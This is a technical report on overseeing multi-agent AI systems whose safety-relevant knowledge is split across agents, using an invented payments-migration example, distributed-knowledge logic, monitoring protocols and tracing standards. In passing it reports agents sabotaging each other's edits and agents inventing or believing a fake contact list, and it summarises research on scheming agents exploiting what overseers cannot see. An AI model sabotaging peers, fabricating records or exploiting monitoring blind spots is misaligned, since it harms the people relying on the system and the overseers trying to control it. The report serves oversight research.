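# Overseeing multi-agent systems whose knowledge is spread across many agents

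## How knowledge ends up spread across agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents whose work affects one another. Each agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and plans again. Developers use several agents when a job is too big for one, or goes faster when many work at once. Dividing the work creates a problem for the overseer, the person or program responsible for knowing what the whole system is doing and for stepping in. Each agent sees only its own instructions, messages and tool results, so a fact that matters to safety may follow from what several agents have seen even though none of them has seen enough to work it out.

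An agent's context is all the text it can see when it acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, points out that two copies of one model with different contexts behave as separate agents. In many teams one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A handoff is a message that passes a task or a result from one agent to another. Agents also affect each other through a shared workspace, meaning files, databases or message boards that several of them read and write. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board.

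These teams have become large. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a team of sixteen agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds working at once on a single project at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. In November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a team of 1,000 at Anthropic. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, each on its own isolated virtual machine, and shared a code repository and a database. In 28.7 hours they reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. There may have been a larger team, as *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) mentions an OpenAI run with roughly 10,000 agents. But Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry in mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside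 coding, though different employees' agents already encounter each other in documents, calendars and codebases.

### Four ways the knowledge splits

Developers separate contexts on purpose. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) describes how Cursor had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. Planner agents divided up the goal and left all the coding to worker agents, which did no planning. Lin explains that this works because an agent doing both has to hold the wide goal and the fine detail in one context, and neglects one of them. As a result, a planner does not know what its workers found unless they report it.

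Parallel work leaves agents of equal rank unaware of each other. In Cursor's older system, planners unaware of one another built the same thing in different ways. One run produced 54 packages of code, three of them for SQL, while the newer system settled on nine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a worse case. Researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The conflict was apparent only from all three instructions together. Copies of every model tested quickly treated each other's edits as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. In the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted and often asked a human to step in.

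Agents lose details when they hand off tasks to each other. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Some systems avoid this loss by passing on the whole original context with every handoff, but a large team of agents that did this everywhere would lose the narrow contexts it was meant to have.

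Changes to shared files can mislead agents without any message. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans kept telling them there was no list. In Cursor's older run, 1,173 agents touched one file and produced 7,771 merge conflicts. Version-control software flags these conflicts when two edits overlap, but it doesn't flag an edit that leaves every other line intact and makes another agent's assumption false.

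### An invented example: the payments migration

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company sets forty agents to move its payments database to a new server. On Monday the backup agent pauses the backups because they slow the copying. On Wednesday the checking agent compares the two databases, finds that 3% of the rows did not copy, all of them payments taken since the pause, and lists them for a second attempt. The cleanup agent has instructions to delete the old table on Thursday night, whether or not the second attempt has happened. The other thirty-seven agents copy data, rewrite queries and update documentation. The backup service makes the only other copies of the data.

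Each log looks normal. Engineers do pause backups during a migration, first copies are often incomplete, and deleting the old table is the usual last step. Together, though, the logs imply that the company will permanently lose 3% of its payment records on Thursday night. A reader needs all three logs to see this. Without the backup agent's log, the reader could assume the missing rows were safe in a backup. Without the checking agent's log, they could assume the copy was complete, and without the cleanup agent's log, they could assume the old table would be kept. The loss is a joint fact, meaning one that follows from what several agents know together but not from what any one of them knows alone.

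### What it means for a group to know something

Computer scientists worked out the relevant concepts for networks of processors decades before language-model agents existed. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, start from the set of all the ways a system could run. A point is one such run at one moment. At each point an agent has a view, which depends only on what it started with and what it has sent, received or observed since. An agent knows *p* at a point if *p* is true at every point where that agent would have the same view.

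A group has distributed knowledge of *p* if *p* holds at every point where each member would have the same view as it has now. Pooling the members' views leaves fewer situations possible, because one member can rule out what another cannot. For example, the checking agent's view is compatible with the backups having run all week, but the backup agent's view rules that out.

Let *p* be the fact that the table due for deletion holds the only copy of 3% of the rows. We distinguish four states of knowledge about *p*.

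| State | Condition | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge (D) | *p* holds in every situation that the members' combined views leave open | The forty logs as they stand |
| Some agent knows (S) | At least one member's own view settles *p* | The checking agent reads the other two logs |
| Every agent knows (E) | Each member's own view settles *p* | All forty agents read a private warning |
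| Common knowledge (C) | Everyone knows *p*, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end | All forty witness one public announcement, and each witnesses the others doing so |

Each state implies the weaker ones: C*p* ⇒ E*p* ⇒ S*p* ⇒ D*p* ⇒ *p*. Infinitely many levels lie between E and C (everyone knows that everyone knows *p*, and so on).

Common knowledge matters when agents must act together or not at all. Suppose two agents have to switch incoming payments to the new server at the same instant, but messages between them sometimes get lost. Halpern and Moses discuss this as the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will win only if both attack, and a messenger between them may be captured. General A's message informs B of the plan, but A does not know that it arrived. Once A receives B's acknowledgement, A knows that the message arrived, but B does not know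 that the acknowledgement did. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, and no finite number of deliveries produces common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that common knowledge, strictly speaking, is unattainable in practical distributed systems, although weaker variants can be attained. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition that supports the same analyses in changing settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

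An overseer needs much less than common knowledge. To save the payments, one party with the authority to stop the cleanup agent has to know *p* by Thursday night, and the other agents don't need to know it. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that somebody holds. Their example is detecting deadlock, where processes wait on one another in a circle and no single process can tell. The impossibility result for common knowledge does not rule out fact discovery.

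The definition also explains why the assumption about backups is needed. Without it, the three agents' views would be consistent with a fourth agent having saved a copy of the table. The three would then have no distributed knowledge of the loss, and an overseer would also need the other thirty-seven logs to confirm that nobody had made a copy.

This definition needs care when applied to language models. It counts a group as knowing everything that follows from its members' views, even if no one draws the conclusion. Halpern and Moses contrast this with a stricter reading, on which a processor knows only what its storage explicitly contains. A language model can have all three facts in its context and fail to connect them, and Anthropic found that groups of agents holding the decisive facts separately choose far worse than one agent that has them all. The definition also requires that anything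 known be true, but agents' records can be false, like the contact list in the AI Village, and pooling them may produce a false conclusion that is well supported by the records.

All the levels coincide in one arrangement, when processors base everything they know on a common memory. A shared workspace helps but only partly achieves this. Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and Martin's 1,000 agents used their common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. But an agent acts on its context, which doesn't include a note in a database until the agent reads it, so the workspace spreads only the facts that one agent writes down and another looks up.

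### Too much to read, or nowhere to read it

Reid and colleagues distinguish the problem of scattered knowledge from the problem of volume. Forty agents write more than a person can comfortably read, and when agents outpace their reviewers, the paper calls the result "oversight saturation". It treats "distributed multi-agent state" as a separate risk factor, in which context, reasoning and decisions are scattered across many agents and handoffs, and no single record has the whole picture. This makes the system's work illegible to overseers even when every individual log is clear, and makes it harder to determine afterwards which agent caused a failure.

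A smaller version of the migration shows how spread-out knowledge differs from a large volume of text. If only the three crucial agents remained, each with a ten-line log, anyone could read all thirty lines in a minute or two, but no line would mention data loss. If a lone agent instead wrote a million lines, one of which recorded that the agent was about to delete the only copy of the payments, the problem would be volume, and a text search might solve it.

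Methods for handling a large volume of logs can still leave no single reviewer with all the facts needed to see a problem. If forty reviewers read one log each, every log gets read, but the knowledge is now spread across the reviewers. A reviewer who reads only the riskiest actions might find the deletion but would probably miss the paused backups, and the deletion looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the backups were paused.

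### Why delegation leaves things unobserved

Economists study a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, who then knows things about the work that the principal cannot easily find out. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this to teams of language models. Their first premise is that agents receive task-specific inputs that do not automatically reach the principal. Their second is that full observation takes a lot of work, since the principal would need to obtain and process every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning trace. They conclude that the principal does not observe some task-relevant information at the time.

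The difficulty of checking depends on who the principal is. A human has limited time, and checking stops being practical once it takes longer than the task itself. A model's written reasoning may also not match the computation that produced its decision. A language model acting as principal can run for longer, but its context is finite, and models tend to lose information in long contexts.

Rauba and colleagues focus mainly on scheming, where agents exploit what the principal cannot see to pursue their own goals. They hold that unequal information alone does no harm if the agents report truthfully and their incentives match the principal's. The migration is a counterexample, because all forty agents are honest and on task but the payments are still lost. An honest agent leaves out of its report whatever it has no reason to consider relevant, and the backup agent's pause is relevant only because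 of two facts that the agent has never seen.

The premise about cost looks weaker than it did at the start of 2026. In the 1,000-agent run, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed each of the team's actions offline. Lin also puts the cost of reviewing agents' work well below the cost of the work. Inspecting every step is evidently affordable, at least for companies like these. But under the premise, the principal has to process everything together, which takes more than inspecting each step. The Fermat team produced about two billion tokens (word fragments) of output, far more than a model can hold in one context. And a checker that takes actions one at a time would approve a paused backup, a list of missing rows and a scheduled deletion, because each is reasonable on its own.

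Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will make agents fully observable. They reply that a model's internal computations would remain hard to interpret even for a principal with access to them, and that without monitoring costs there would be little reason to delegate at all. The second reply is unconvincing because there are other reasons to delegate. Cursor, for example, separates planners from workers because each does better with a narrow context, which would be true even without monitoring costs. This is a reason for planners not to read the workers' logs, but an overseer outside the chain of delegation can read them without making anyone's planning worse.

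Finding out which records belong together still takes a lot of work. There are 9,880 ways to pick three logs out of forty, and about 166 million ways to pick three out of a thousand. Once the logs no longer fit in a single context, an overseer with no idea what to look for has little chance of comparing the right three before Thursday night.

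## Which facts about the whole system must be watched, and what each costs

An overseer who knows what to look for can skip nearly all of those 9,880 combinations. One way to work out what to look for is to start from a harm and list what would have to be true of the whole system for it to happen. The company loses payments for good if an agent is going to delete the old table, the table holds rows that the new server lacks, and no other copy of those rows exists. The overseer can check these conditions in the logs of the cleanup agent, the checking agent and the backup agent, respectively. It can identify all three conditions and their logs on Monday morning, before anything has gone wrong.

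Questions like this concern the joint state, meaning the states of all the agents and of everything they share, taken together. They fall into five kinds, which differ in how much information has to reach one place before anyone can answer them:

- Facts inside one agent: the backup agent has paused the backups.
- Totals: the forty agents have together spent more than $1,000.
- Relations between agents: two agents have changed the same payment record.
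- Order in time: the cleanup agent deletes the old table before the second copying attempt finishes.
- Things that should have happened and did not: nobody has restarted the backups.

The threatened loss of payments involves several kinds of fact. The rows on the checking agent's list are in the table that the cleanup agent will delete, which is a relation. The deletion may come before the second attempt, which is a matter of order, and nobody has made another copy, which is an absence. Splitting a question into parts like this helps because each part has its own easiest check.

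Facts inside one agent are the easy case, since a monitor that reads only the backup agent's log can find the pause. But it will report the pause only if somebody has told it that pauses matter this week, which is what the written question is for. This works only for harms that somebody thought of in advance. (Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity without a prepared question, belong with the methods for condensing records.)

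### What checks on single agents cannot find

Suppose one agent in the migration writes payment times to the new server in either universal or local time. Another agent rewrites the reports that read those times, and assumes one or the other. Either choice is ordinary, but the reports are wrong exactly when the two agents choose differently.

Call the choices X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Y is then the exclusive-or of the two bits. Suppose also that the choices are independent and that each value is equally likely. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that learning X removes. Before anyone looks, Y is a coin toss, with one bit of uncertainty. After a monitor reads X₁ = 0, the reports are wrong if X₂ = 1 and right if X₂ = 0, so Y is still a coin toss. The same goes for every other single reading:

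I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit.

A more capable monitor does not help, because any verdict computed from X₁ alone also has zero mutual information with Y. Forty monitors that each read one agent and raise an alarm when something looks wrong don't help either, because neither choice looks wrong. The monitors would have to pass on the choices themselves, and something would have to compare them. That takes two bits, but the hard part is knowing that these two bits need to be compared.

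Exclusive-or is the extreme case, and most joint facts leave some trace in single logs. Suppose payments are lost only when three conditions all hold, and each holds independently in half of all migrations. One migration in eight then ends in a loss. If a monitor can check only one condition, whether backups are paused, it can raise its estimate to one in four when they are. On average, this check removes about 0.14 of the 0.54 bits of uncertainty about whether a loss will occur. A monitor that stopped the migration whenever backups were paused would be wrong three times out of four.

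### Synergy, and the dispute over measuring it

Information that sources give only in combination has a name, synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided what two sources reveal about a target into information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂), redundant information that both supply (Red), and synergistic information that only the pair supplies (Syn). The parts have to satisfy three equations:

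I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

For the exclusive-or, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1, so the whole bit is synergy if no part can be negative. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give a plainer example of synergy, in which one letter is encrypted and a second explains how to decrypt it. Two copies of the same unencrypted letter would be pure redundancy.

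In most other cases, three equations do not determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer defined it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Critics soon objected with a case in which the sources are two independent bits and the target is a copy of both, so each source gives one bit of information and the pair gives two. Under the original definition, the sources share one redundant bit, which forces the synergy to be one bit as well. The critics held that independent bits share nothing, in which case each source has one unique bit and there is no synergy.

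Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus. Part of the reason is that attractive requirements contradict each other. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part non-negative and give the critics' answer in the copying case. The counterexample uses two fair bits and their exclusive-or as three sources. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) add further impossibility theorems. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) orders several established measures and finds that those which hold less of the observed distribution fixed allow more redundancy. The equations fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a measure that gives a higher value for one also gives a higher value for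 the other on the same data.

An overseer can mostly ignore this dispute. Whether a fact needs pooling depends on how much the sources reveal separately and how much they reveal together. All sides calculate those quantities the same way but disagree about how to divide the total. The number of variables is a more serious obstacle. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the full decomposition as infeasible for six or more variables and list workarounds, such as computing it for small subsets and combining the results. Forty agents form 780 pairs, which is a manageable number, but testing pairs can miss a fact that only shows up when three logs are combined.

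Synergy might still help detect that agents have begun to act jointly, without anyone having to write a question first. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others were playing, and were told only whether the group's sum was too high or too low. If they all react to "too high" in the same way, the group overshoots in the other direction, so they do better by settling into different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with an invented persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

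One of the tests asks whether the group's error V predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive S points to synergy, but the test is conservative. When several agents' guesses carry the same information, S subtracts that information several times and can turn negative even when synergy is present.

Corrected estimates of S were above zero in all three conditions, and a separate test on pairs of agents gave the same result. Only the groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents showed stable coordination, meaning that three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. Even in those groups, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Three of the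 four other models that Riedl tried gave similar results, while the small Llama 8B largely failed at the game.

These tests are far from usable as monitors. On the test above, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, but an overseer usually has one team to judge. Riedl also notes that the results rest on a single task. Even a positive result would show only that the agents' behavior had become interdependent. Most teams are meant to work interdependently, so the result wouldn't show whether anything was wrong.

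### Totals

Suppose the forty agents may spend $1,000 between them, and each pays from its own account, so no single account shows the total. The simplest monitor gives each agent an alarm at $25. While every agent is below $25, the total must be below 40 × $25 = $1,000, so the agents can't exceed the budget without setting off an alarm. Yi, in *Tracking Distributed Data*, calls this a "safe zone". But one agent that spends $26 sets off its alarm even if the other thirty-nine have spent nothing. Alarms at $30 would go off less often, but the total could reach almost $1,200 without setting one off. No fixed limit per agent prevents both false alarms and missed overspending.

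A local alarm can instead trigger a count, as the slides *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012) describe. When one agent reaches $25, a coordinator asks all the agents what they have spent. If the other thirty-nine have spent $5 each, the total is $220, and the coordinator divides the remaining $780 into new allowances of $19.50 per agent.

Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, give a protocol that does not need the count. With a limit τ and *k* agents, each agent sends a one-bit signal each time it spends another τ/(2*k*), which here is $12.50. After forty signals, the coordinator can conclude that the agents have spent at least $500, and that the total is below $1,000 because each agent has less than $12.50 unreported. It then tells them to halve the step to $6.25, and each agent carries its unreported remainder forward. The next two steps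 are about $3.13 and $1.56.

| Round | Step per signal | Reported total after 40 signals | True total at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | $500 | $500 to $1,000 |
| 2 | $6.25 | $750 | $750 to $1,000 |
| 3 | $3.13 | $875 | $875 to $1,000 |
| 4 | $1.56 | $937.50 | $937.50 to $1,000 |

An alarm at the end of round four comes before the limit is reached, and at most 6.25% early. It takes 160 signals from the agents and three announcements to each of the forty agents, for a total of 280 very short messages. Agents must signal before they pay, since otherwise a single large purchase could push spending past the limit before the alarm.

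If the alarm may come early by a fraction ε, the protocol sends O(*k* log 1/ε) bits, where O means "at most some constant times". Cormode and colleagues also prove that any protocol without randomness must send Ω(*k* log 1/(ε*k*)) bits, where Ω means "at least some constant times", so their protocol is close to the best possible. An exact alarm takes O(*k* log τ) bits.

With randomness, the number of signals needed can fall to O(1/ε² · log 1/δ), where δ is the chance of an error, regardless of the number of agents. The agents signal only some of the time, and the coordinator estimates the total from the number of signals. But with the constants in the published proof, raising an alarm at most 6.25% early takes almost 24,000 signals, and the alarm may still be wrong a third of the time. By that reckoning, the halving protocol needs far fewer signals for a team of forty, and it keeps its advantage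 until the team has about 3,400 agents.

Some quantities can't be found by adding up the agents' counts. If the overseer wants to know how many different customer records the agents have changed, a record that two agents changed should count once, but neither agent can tell that the other has counted it. Woodruff and Zhang (2011), in *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, prove that even an approximate count needs on the order of *k*/ε² bits, leaving aside logarithmic factors, where *k* is the number of agents and ε is the relative error. For forty agents and 6.25% accuracy, *k*/ε² is 10,240, whereas *k* log 1/ε is 160. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2013), in *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*, report that an exact count needs on the order of *nk* bits in the worst case, where *n* is the number of possible records, which is about what it takes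 for every agent to send its whole set.

All these protocols also assume that the quantity never falls. Woodruff and Zhang point out that, for many functions, monitoring takes far more communication if the quantity can fall. Refunds would cause this problem for the spending limit. An overseer can avoid it by tracking gross spending, which never falls, but some alarms will then come early.

The theory grew out of sensor networks, where sending a message drains a battery. In *The continuous distributed monitoring model*, Cormode (2013) explicitly assumes that gathering all the observations in one place takes too many resources. This often isn't true of a company's own agents. If all forty agents pay from one account, for example, the overseer can read the balance. The protocols become useful when the accounts are separate, or when each agent's report would be long and take a lot of work to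 process.

### Quantities that an agent cannot judge from its own share

Local alarms work for sums because a large total requires at least one large share. Other functions lack this property. *A Geometric Approach to Monitoring Threshold Functions over Distributed Data Streams* (Sharfman, Schuster and Keren, 2007) gives the example f(x) = 6x − x² with an alarm threshold of 1. If two nodes hold 0 and 6, f is 0 at both, but it is 9 at their average, 3. If they hold 10 and 20, f is below the threshold at both nodes and at the average. The local values of f therefore do not show whether f at the average is above or below the threshold.

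Their more practical example, a spam filter, also applies to the migration. Suppose one agent copies only payments from before Monday's pause and every row succeeds, while another copies the same number of later payments and every row fails. The overseer wants to know whether failure depends on the date. Neither agent's figures show a connection, because each agent has seen payments from only one side of the pause and only one result. The information gain, which measures how much knowing the date reduces uncertainty about the result, is 0 for each agent's figures alone and 1 bit for the combined figures.

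In Sharfman and colleagues' solution, each node monitors a region around its data. Every node stores an estimate *e*, the average from the last time the nodes shared their values. Node *i* adds to *e* any change in its own data since then, which gives a point *u*ᵢ. The current average of all the data equals the average of these points, so it lies somewhere in the shape they span. No node can locate it, because each has only its own point. But Sharfman and colleagues prove that a set of balls, one per node, always covers that shape. Each ball has the line from *e* to *u*ᵢ as its diameter, so a node can compute its own ball without help. If *f* stays on the same side of the threshold throughout every ball, it is on that side at the current average too, and no node needs to send anything.

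In the first example, suppose both nodes start at 0, so *e* = 0, and one moves to 6. In one dimension, its ball is the interval from 0 to 6. The interval contains 3, where f is 9, so the node reports even though f at its own value is still 0.

The method catches every crossing, but it also produces false alarms. A coordinator can resolve some of them by averaging a node's point with its own, without contacting the other nodes. With f(x) = (x − 5)², a threshold of 9 and *e* = 5, any point from 2 to 8 is safe. A node at 1 breaks the rule, but if the coordinator's point is 4, the two average 2.5, which is safe, and both can continue from there.

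The theorem guarantees correct answers but doesn't limit how often nodes must report. In the version without a coordinator, one violation can, in the worst case, make every node broadcast. Sharfman and colleagues report far fewer messages on real data, and they suggest allowing a margin of error around the threshold, because values that hover there would otherwise trigger constant messages. The method also needs numbers that the overseer can average, so it suits error counts and response times but doesn't work on the three logs in the payments example, which are text.

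### Did two agents touch the same record?

Two agents that change the same payment record can undo each other's work without either noticing. Theorists call the problem of detecting such an overlap set disjointness. Each of two parties holds a set drawn from *n* possible items, and they want to know whether the sets share an item. Braverman and colleagues recall that without randomness the parties must exchange at least *n* + 1 bits, about as many as one party would use to send its whole set.

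To prove this, suppose one agent holds a set S of the *n* records and the other holds everything outside S. There are 2ⁿ such pairs, and the right answer for each is "no overlap". Now suppose two of these pairs, built from different sets S and T, led to the same exchange of messages. Each agent reacts only to its own set and the messages it receives, so an agent holding S, paired with one holding everything outside T, would go through the same exchange and reach the same answer. So would an agent holding T, paired with one holding everything outside S. But because S and T differ, at least one of these mixed pairs does overlap, and the protocol gets it wrong. A correct protocol therefore needs a different exchange for each of the 2ⁿ pairs and at least one more for "overlap", which takes *n* + 1 bits.

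Even randomized protocols that may sometimes err need Ω(*n*) bits, though this is much harder to prove. For *k* parties who communicate by private messages, Braverman and colleagues prove a bound of Ω(*nk*) when *k* is large enough relative to *n*, and *Tribes Is Hard in the Message Passing Model* (2016) extends it to any number of parties. In their hardest cases, the sets almost never have a common item. The parties need this much communication because they have to be right about the rare inputs that do, so a monitor needs it even when there is no common item to find.

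The *k*-party bound concerns an item that all the sets contain, whereas an overseer wants to know whether any two agents share an item. *On Fine-Grained Distinct Element Estimation* (2025) deals with this pairwise version for several players, and the communication required is also on the order of *n*.

Despite these bounds, collecting the sets can take little communication in practice. If the database has ten million payment records, *n* bits come to 1.25 megabytes, which each of forty agents could easily send. The bounds only rule out an exact monitor that always needs much less communication than collecting the sets.

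The worst case also involves agents that touch a large share of all the records. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result by Håstad and Wigderson for two parties that each hold a set of fixed size *s*. Their randomized protocol needs only O(*s*) bits, however many records exist. The parties share a long list of random sets, each containing about half of all the records. One party names a set on the list that contains all of its own items, which takes about *s* bits. If the two parties have nothing in common, about half of the other party's items fall outside the named set, and that party discards them. Then they swap roles, and the messages keep shrinking. Two agents with 500 records each would need roughly 1,500 bits. Finding suitable random sets would take far too much computation at that size, but the protocol is also unnecessary there, because sending 500 record numbers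 of 24 bits each takes only 12,000 bits.

In an even simpler case, each agent works on one file at a time and the overseer checks whether any two are working on the same file. *Tight Network Topology Dependent Bounds on Rounds of Communication* (2016) notes that total communication is lowest when every party sends a hash, a short fingerprint of its input, to one node that compares the hashes.

Better still, the overseer can make the relation visible in one place. If every change to a payment goes through a single database service, that service's log can include all the record numbers, and the overseer can check that one log to see whether two agents changed the same record. Martin's 1,000 agents did something similar when they claimed tasks through a common database. The arrangement fails if an agent can change the data by another route.

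All of this assumes that a shared item has the same name wherever it appears, which isn't true in the payments example. The backup agent's log mentions a pause on Monday, the checking agent's log has a list of rows, and the cleanup agent's log has the name of a table, so a program that looks for matching identifiers finds none. Somebody has to know that the rows are in the table and that the pause covers their dates, and communication bounds don't measure the effort of working that out.

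### Order and absence

To check the order of two events, an overseer needs to know about both and have some evidence of which came first. Clock times may not be good enough evidence when agents run on different machines. The section on putting records into a consistent order covers this problem.

Establishing that something has not happened takes more information than establishing that it has. One reliable record is enough to show that somebody has restarted the backups, but to show that nobody has, an overseer needs a report from every agent that could have done it and must know that their records are complete up to the present. In the migration, assuming that only the backup service makes copies removes the need for thirty-seven such reports.

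Detecting that something hasn't happened also requires a deadline. If a second copying attempt hasn't happened by Wednesday afternoon, there is no cause for concern, but if it still hasn't happened by Thursday night, it is an emergency. When no message arrives from an agent, the agent may have done nothing, crashed, or sent a message that got lost. Regular status messages reduce this doubt, but their overhead grows with the number of agents and the frequency of the messages.

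It often takes less work to forbid the cleanup agent to delete anything until it has a fresh comparison showing no missing rows. The company then checks for that one record instead of watching for a second attempt that fails to happen, and if the record never arrives, the table stays. The company would still need to have thought of the danger by Thursday.

The table below gives the minimum amount of information that must reach one place for each kind of fact. *k* is the number of agents, ε is the error the overseer will accept, *n* is the number of possible records, and *s* is the number of records each agent touches.

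| Kind of fact | Example from the migration | Least information to bring together |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one agent | The backup agent has paused the backups | Nothing from other agents; one alert from a monitor that knows the event matters |
| Total | The agents have spent more than $1,000 | A few signals per agent, on the order of *k* log 1/ε bits; about *k*/ε² for a count of different items |
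| Relation between agents | Two agents have changed the same record | The relevant details from both agents; for an exact check on two sets, on the order of *n* bits in the worst case and *s* when each agent touches few records |
| Order in time | The deletion comes before the second attempt finishes | Both events, with evidence of which came first |
| Something that did not happen | Nobody has restarted the backups | A complete record up to the deadline from every agent that could have acted, or from the one place where the action would show |

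## Recording what each agent was told, did and changed

An overseer can combine facts only if somebody has recorded them. In the payments example, the agents' logs contain the pause, the missing rows and the planned deletion. But if the company had recorded its agents using a leading open standard with its default settings, the logs would contain none of these facts.

### Following a task from one agent to the next

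Engineers faced a similar problem before language models existed, because one click on a web page can set off work on hundreds of servers. They solved it with distributed tracing. A span is the record of one operation, such as a database query, with its start and end times. A trace is the linked set of spans that belong to one task. Dapper, an internal Google system that the company described publicly in 2010, made this design well known. It works like this:

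1. The program that starts a task makes up a random trace identifier, plus a span identifier for its own operation.
2. When it calls another program, it attaches both identifiers to the call.
3. The program that receives the call starts its own span with a new span identifier. It copies the trace identifier and stores the caller's span identifier as the new span's parent.
4. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector without waiting for the others.
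5. The storage system gathers all the spans with one trace identifier and uses the parent links to rebuild the tree of calls.

Programs from different makers have to agree on where the identifiers go. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, puts them in a header named `traceparent`. The header contains a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the caller's span identifier (16 digits) and flags, one of which shows whether the caller is recording the trace. *Observability in 2026* notes that an older format called B3 is still in use.

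Suppose that on Wednesday the checking agent finishes its comparison and hands the missing rows to a copying agent, which puts them in a queue for the second attempt. With the identifiers shortened to two characters, the trace of this handoff might look like this:

| Trace | Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f | a1 | none | Checking agent runs | 14:00:00 | 14:09:40 |
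| 7f | b2 | a1 | Checking agent compares the databases | 14:00:05 | 14:08:50 |
| 7f | c3 | a1 | Copying agent runs | 14:09:00 | 14:09:35 |
| 7f | d4 | c3 | Copying agent adds rows to the queue | 14:09:20 | 14:09:21 |

To find out why those rows are in the queue, an overseer can follow the parent links from d4 to c3 and then to a1, the checking agent's run.

The trace does not include the paused backups or the planned deletion. The backup agent and the cleanup agent have separate tasks that no call connects to the checking agent's task, so their spans have different trace identifiers. Parent links connect an operation only to whatever called it, so they do not connect the three facts behind the lost payments. To find those facts together, an overseer needs an identifier that all three traces share, such as a migration number.

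OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats and tools for tracing, has made this easier. In its June newsletter on the project, Datadog (2026) describes a new part of the specification that lets a developer attach a value to a context once, and every record made in that context then inherits it. At the time, OpenTelemetry's software libraries had not yet adopted the feature. Even with it, whoever starts each of the three tasks has to supply the same migration number.

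### Common names for what agents do

If one agent's software stores a tool's name under `tool` and another's stores it under `function_name`, a search for one will miss the other. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of agreed names, called semantic conventions. According to Greptime (2026), the project formed a group in April 2024 to write them for generative AI. The group began with calls to language models and later moved on to agents and tools.

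The conventions define a kind of span for each type of operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes an `invoke_agent` span, which covers one agent's run and has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model it uses and the number of tokens it reads and writes. A later version of the page adds `invoke_workflow`, for a predefined procedure that runs several agents and steps. An `execute_tool` span covers a single tool call. If the company ran the whole migration as one workflow, all forty agents' spans could be nested under a single `invoke_workflow` span and share its trace identifier.

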